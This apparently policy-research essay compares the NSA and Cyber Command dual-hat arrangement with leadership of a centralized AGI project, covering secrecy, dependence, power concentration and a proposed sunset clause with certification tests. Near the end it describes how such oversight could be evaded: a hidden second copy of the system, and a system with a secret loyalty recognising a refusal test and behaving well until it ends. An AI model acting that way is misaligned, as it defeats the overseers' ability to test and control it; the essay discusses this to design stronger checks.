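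The same model shows how an agency can come to depend on an AI system. On June 12, 2026, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. In response, Anthropic paused both for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A week later, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos, though Defense One's sources thought the agency might keep earlier versions.

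The government can end its dependence on an AI system in days if it is willing to go without the system. If the work has to continue, ending the dependence takes longer because someone must first build or buy a replacement. This would get harder as more of the government came to use the project. If the State Department, the Army and the Treasury all relied on it every day, each would have a reason to oppose a risky reorganization. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that governments could depend so heavily on advanced AI for critical operations that power shifts away from them without anyone having planned it.

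### Secrets that the leader can't explain either

Rudd presumably understood what the NSA's testers had done, whatever Warner took him to mean, but an AGI leader might not fully understand the system's advice. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of official secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box" in a 2025 book and an earlier Just Security article, both titled *The Double Black Box*.

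The first box is classification. Congress has few expert staff to examine secret programs, and courts usually defer to the executive branch on national security. The second is the AI system, because users and even programmers generally can't see why it made a recommendation. Deeks argues that this opacity worsens four existing problems: finding out whether officials broke the law, judging whether a policy was good, deciding who is to blame for a mistake, and getting officials to justify what they did.

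Suppose an AGI system warns the President that a foreign army will attack within two days, and recommends disabling the army's command network first. If human analysts had produced the warning, a skeptical adviser could ask which source they relied on and who disagreed. The head of the AGI project might only be able to say that the system had usually been right before. Even a completely honest answer could leave the President with little basis for deciding whether to act.

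Some of the difficulties start well before a crisis. In a book review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) explains that government lawyers may struggle to trace the data that went into a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether intelligence officials used AI to write an important report, so they may not know which failures to investigate. They may also not be very eager to find out, since both parties see AI as a way to win a contest with China.

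Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk uses of AI in national security, modeled partly on the covert action rules. The law could require the President to approve such uses personally, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026). Deeks also suggests reports to Congress like those on offensive cyber operations, and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She would also rely on allies and technology companies, because they sometimes see secret programs and have some leverage over the government.

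Patel objects mainly that the reporting rules assume separate events, such as a covert action or a cyberattack. When a system helps commanders all day, there is no obvious moment to notify anyone. This is a serious problem for an AGI project, which might handle millions of requests a day. Congress could require notice of certain requests, such as any that would disable equipment in another country, but someone would have to sort the requests honestly. Patel also doubts that companies will restrain the agencies, because many companies are pressing the government to use more AI.

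Patel points out that the national security agencies' chief AI officers already have two conflicting jobs. They have to promote AI and also make sure it is well tested and respects people's rights. She thinks the agencies could separate these jobs, but worries that the overseers would then be left out of important work. Defenders of the dual hat make much the same argument against separating the NSA and Cyber Command.

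Deeks is probably right that AI will make secret programs harder to oversee, but an AI system is easier to study than an officer in one respect. Investigators could give the system the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to see which details altered its advice, whereas nobody can rerun Admiral Rogers's decisions of 2016 with slightly different facts. They would need their own copy of the system and a full record of its instructions, so a leader who controlled both could prevent the test.

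### Where the comparison breaks down

The dual-hatted officer needs people to carry out his orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this dependence keeps a government in check, since soldiers, police and spies can refuse particular orders, turn against their rulers or let others overthrow them. AI could weaken these checks by doing these people's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the extreme case of a dictator whose army and police force are made up of drones and robots that always obey. Davidson and colleagues describe coup leaders in a similar position.

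If AI reduces the number of people needed for an illegal operation, it could also reduce the chance that someone reports it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an operation needs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI reduces the staff to five, the chance falls to about 5%.

Employees influence each other's decisions about whether to report a secret program, and most probably have much less than a 1% chance of reporting one. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Snowden told the public, though many of those who knew presumably thought it was legal. So staff were an unreliable check even before AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow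 the kind of disobedience that people can show. A system could learn to refuse some orders, but the people who trained it would choose which ones, and they might work for the leader it was supposed to restrain.

Rudd also has superiors who can overrule him and rivals, such as the CIA, with their own intelligence. An AGI leader might have no rivals with comparable capabilities. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project gradually becomes a world government in practice, if AI progress speeds up enough. It also lists less extreme possibilities, such as bottlenecks slowing progress or competitors soon catching up. The race was close in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by less than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many AI tests.

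Concentrating a great deal of power doesn't make disaster certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster should also explain why the available ways of correcting mistakes would fail. That is hard to explain for the dual hat, because a President can dismiss the officer, as Trump did in April 2025. It is easier for an AGI project, because the leader might supply most of the President's information and have systems that could keep working for him after the President dismissed him.

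A project run by several countries might have better checks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that a coalition of democracies would demand them, because each member would fear losing power to the others. That seems plausible, but the members would need their own access to the system. Otherwise they would depend on the project leader's account, as Congress depends on Rudd's.

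Another difference is that private companies build the leading AI systems, whereas the NSA has long made its own hacking tools. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had refused to allow "any lawful use" of its technology. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA anyway. Anthropic therefore limited what the government could do with its system and apparently still kept the NSA as a customer. No outside supplier has a comparable say over all of the dual-hatted officer's work. The government could remove this check by taking over the companies, so a combined AGI project would merge powers that are now mostly separate.

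Mistakes might also be harder to undo in an AGI project. The incoming Biden administration could probably have reversed a last-minute split of the dual hat, and the NSA can sometimes find a new way into a network after losing the old one. But nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. Deeks warns that automated cyber tools on opposing sides could escalate a clash into a full conflict almost by accident. Some AI mistakes would be easier to fix, since a project could return to an earlier version of its system if someone noticed the problem and the project still had that version.

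These differences most weaken the case for one commander. Much of the reassurance about the dual hat comes from the officer's superiors, subordinates and peers, and an AGI leader might have fewer of all three. Separate posts look better by comparison, but only if each leader can check the other's claims about the system. Forethought considers it an open question how well checks and balances could work inside a single project, and the dual hat provides little evidence on this.

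### Six years compared with the pace of AI

Officials reportedly thought that fully splitting the NSA and Cyber Command would take six years, and AI could change a great deal in that time. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year.

| Change at the NSA and Cyber Command | Time | Rise in the best AI score |
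|---|---|---|
| Replacing Haugh with a confirmed leader | Just over 11 months | 14 points (actual) |
| Ending the dual hat | Up to 3 years | 42 points (at the recent rate) |
| Ending it and rebuilding both organizations | Up to 6 years | 84 points (at the recent rate) |

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, a difference of about 36 points. If an AGI project took six years to divide and the trend continued, AI would improve by more than twice that much during the reorganization.

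These projections are rough because the trend covers only about two years and could speed up or slow down, and because points on the index don't measure danger. The six-year figure is also uncertain, and appointing a second leader without a full division would take much less time.

Other measures of progress would give different numbers. The research group METR estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. METR (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Three more years at that rate would make it more than 300 times longer. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly in software. Such a projection is therefore weak evidence of what AI will be able to do.

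Even if the true pace were half what Epoch AI found, a plan that took six years to carry out would be badly out of date by the end. The leaders of an AGI project would need to prepare for a separation before they wanted one, and to review it when the system improved as well as on a set date.

### A clause for an AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. One way would be to put a time limit on the leader's combined powers. As an illustration, with invented thresholds, suppose Congress let one person direct an AGI project and also command operations with its system. The combined post would end after 12 months, or earlier if the project began using a system that scored seven points higher on Epoch AI's index than the last one reviewed. Congress could vote to renew it only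 if an independent certifier had found, within the past 60 days, that the project met five conditions:

1. **Need.** In a realistic exercise, a single leader made at least 90% of urgent decisions on time, while two separate leaders managed less than 70%.
2. **Records.** Computers that the director could not alter kept a copy of every request to the system. The certifier checked 500 at random, and the project had reported all of them accurately to Congress.
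3. **Access.** The certifier's staff could test each new version within 14 days of the project's first use of it.
4. **Refusal.** The certifier sent the system 200 disguised illegal orders from the director's account. The system refused and reported every one.
5. **Readiness to separate.** A different commander ran operations for a week without the director's help, and no essential work stopped.

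Under this clause, a board of five technical and legal experts, chosen by the leaders of both parties in Congress, would do the certifying and have access to all of the project's secrets. Patel reports that Deeks suggests an expert board for national security AI, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. If the board refused to certify or Congress did not vote, the deputy who had led the week-long drill would take over operations until the Senate confirmed a permanent commander.

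The 2016 law on the dual hat keeps the posts together if nobody acts, whereas this clause would separate them. The dual-hatted officer now has little reason to make a split easier, but under the clause, a director who wanted to keep both jobs would have to make sure that someone else could do one of them. However, a project that failed the drill would have to separate the posts just after showing that it wasn't ready to.

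Suppose the director uses the system to spy on political opponents and leaves those requests out of his reports. If he hides one request in every hundred, a random sample of 500 requests has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. If he hides only ten in a million, the chance is about 0.5%. Because a random sample would probably miss rare abuses, even serious ones, the board should also read every request from the director and his closest staff.

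A director could still get around this by running a second copy of the system on computers that the board didn't know about. The board could compare the project's chips and electricity use with its records, but running a system takes far less computing power than training it, so a small copy might escape notice. A system with a secret loyalty might also recognize the refusal test and behave well until it was over. The clause would probably fail against a director who had both a hidden copy and the skill to fool the board.

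A different problem would arise if the combined post were due to expire during a real emergency. Suppose foreign hackers are shutting down hospitals while Congress is stuck in an unrelated argument. This is plausible, since an unrelated dispute helped cause Section 702 to lapse in June 2026. The deputy would at least have practiced for a week, but if two leaders really were slower than one, the change could lead to deaths.

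Congress could let the President extend the director's term once in an emergency, for 30 days, with written notice to the intelligence and defense committees. But the President might learn of the emergency from the director, who would have a good reason to exaggerate it in the last week of his term. Another agency with its own access to the evidence should have to confirm the emergency. If no other agency could do so within a few hours, the President would have to trust the director or risk a change in command during the emergency.

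Finally, if the President could dismiss the board members, he might do so the day before they were due to refuse a certificate. An empty board would issue no certificate, so the combined post would still end unless he also installed friendly replacements. Having congressional leaders choose new members and making those members wait 90 days before certifying anything would help, but a court might strike down those limits. If the President's party controlled Congress, it could also repeal the clause or renew the post every year with little scrutiny.

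Someone would still have to take away the director's control of operations on the day the post expired. Anthropic could cut off the NSA's analysts in June 2026 because the company, not the agency, controlled access to the model. An AGI project could copy that arrangement by making the director's operational passwords expire automatically and letting only the board renew them. This would work as long as the director had no other copy of the system.
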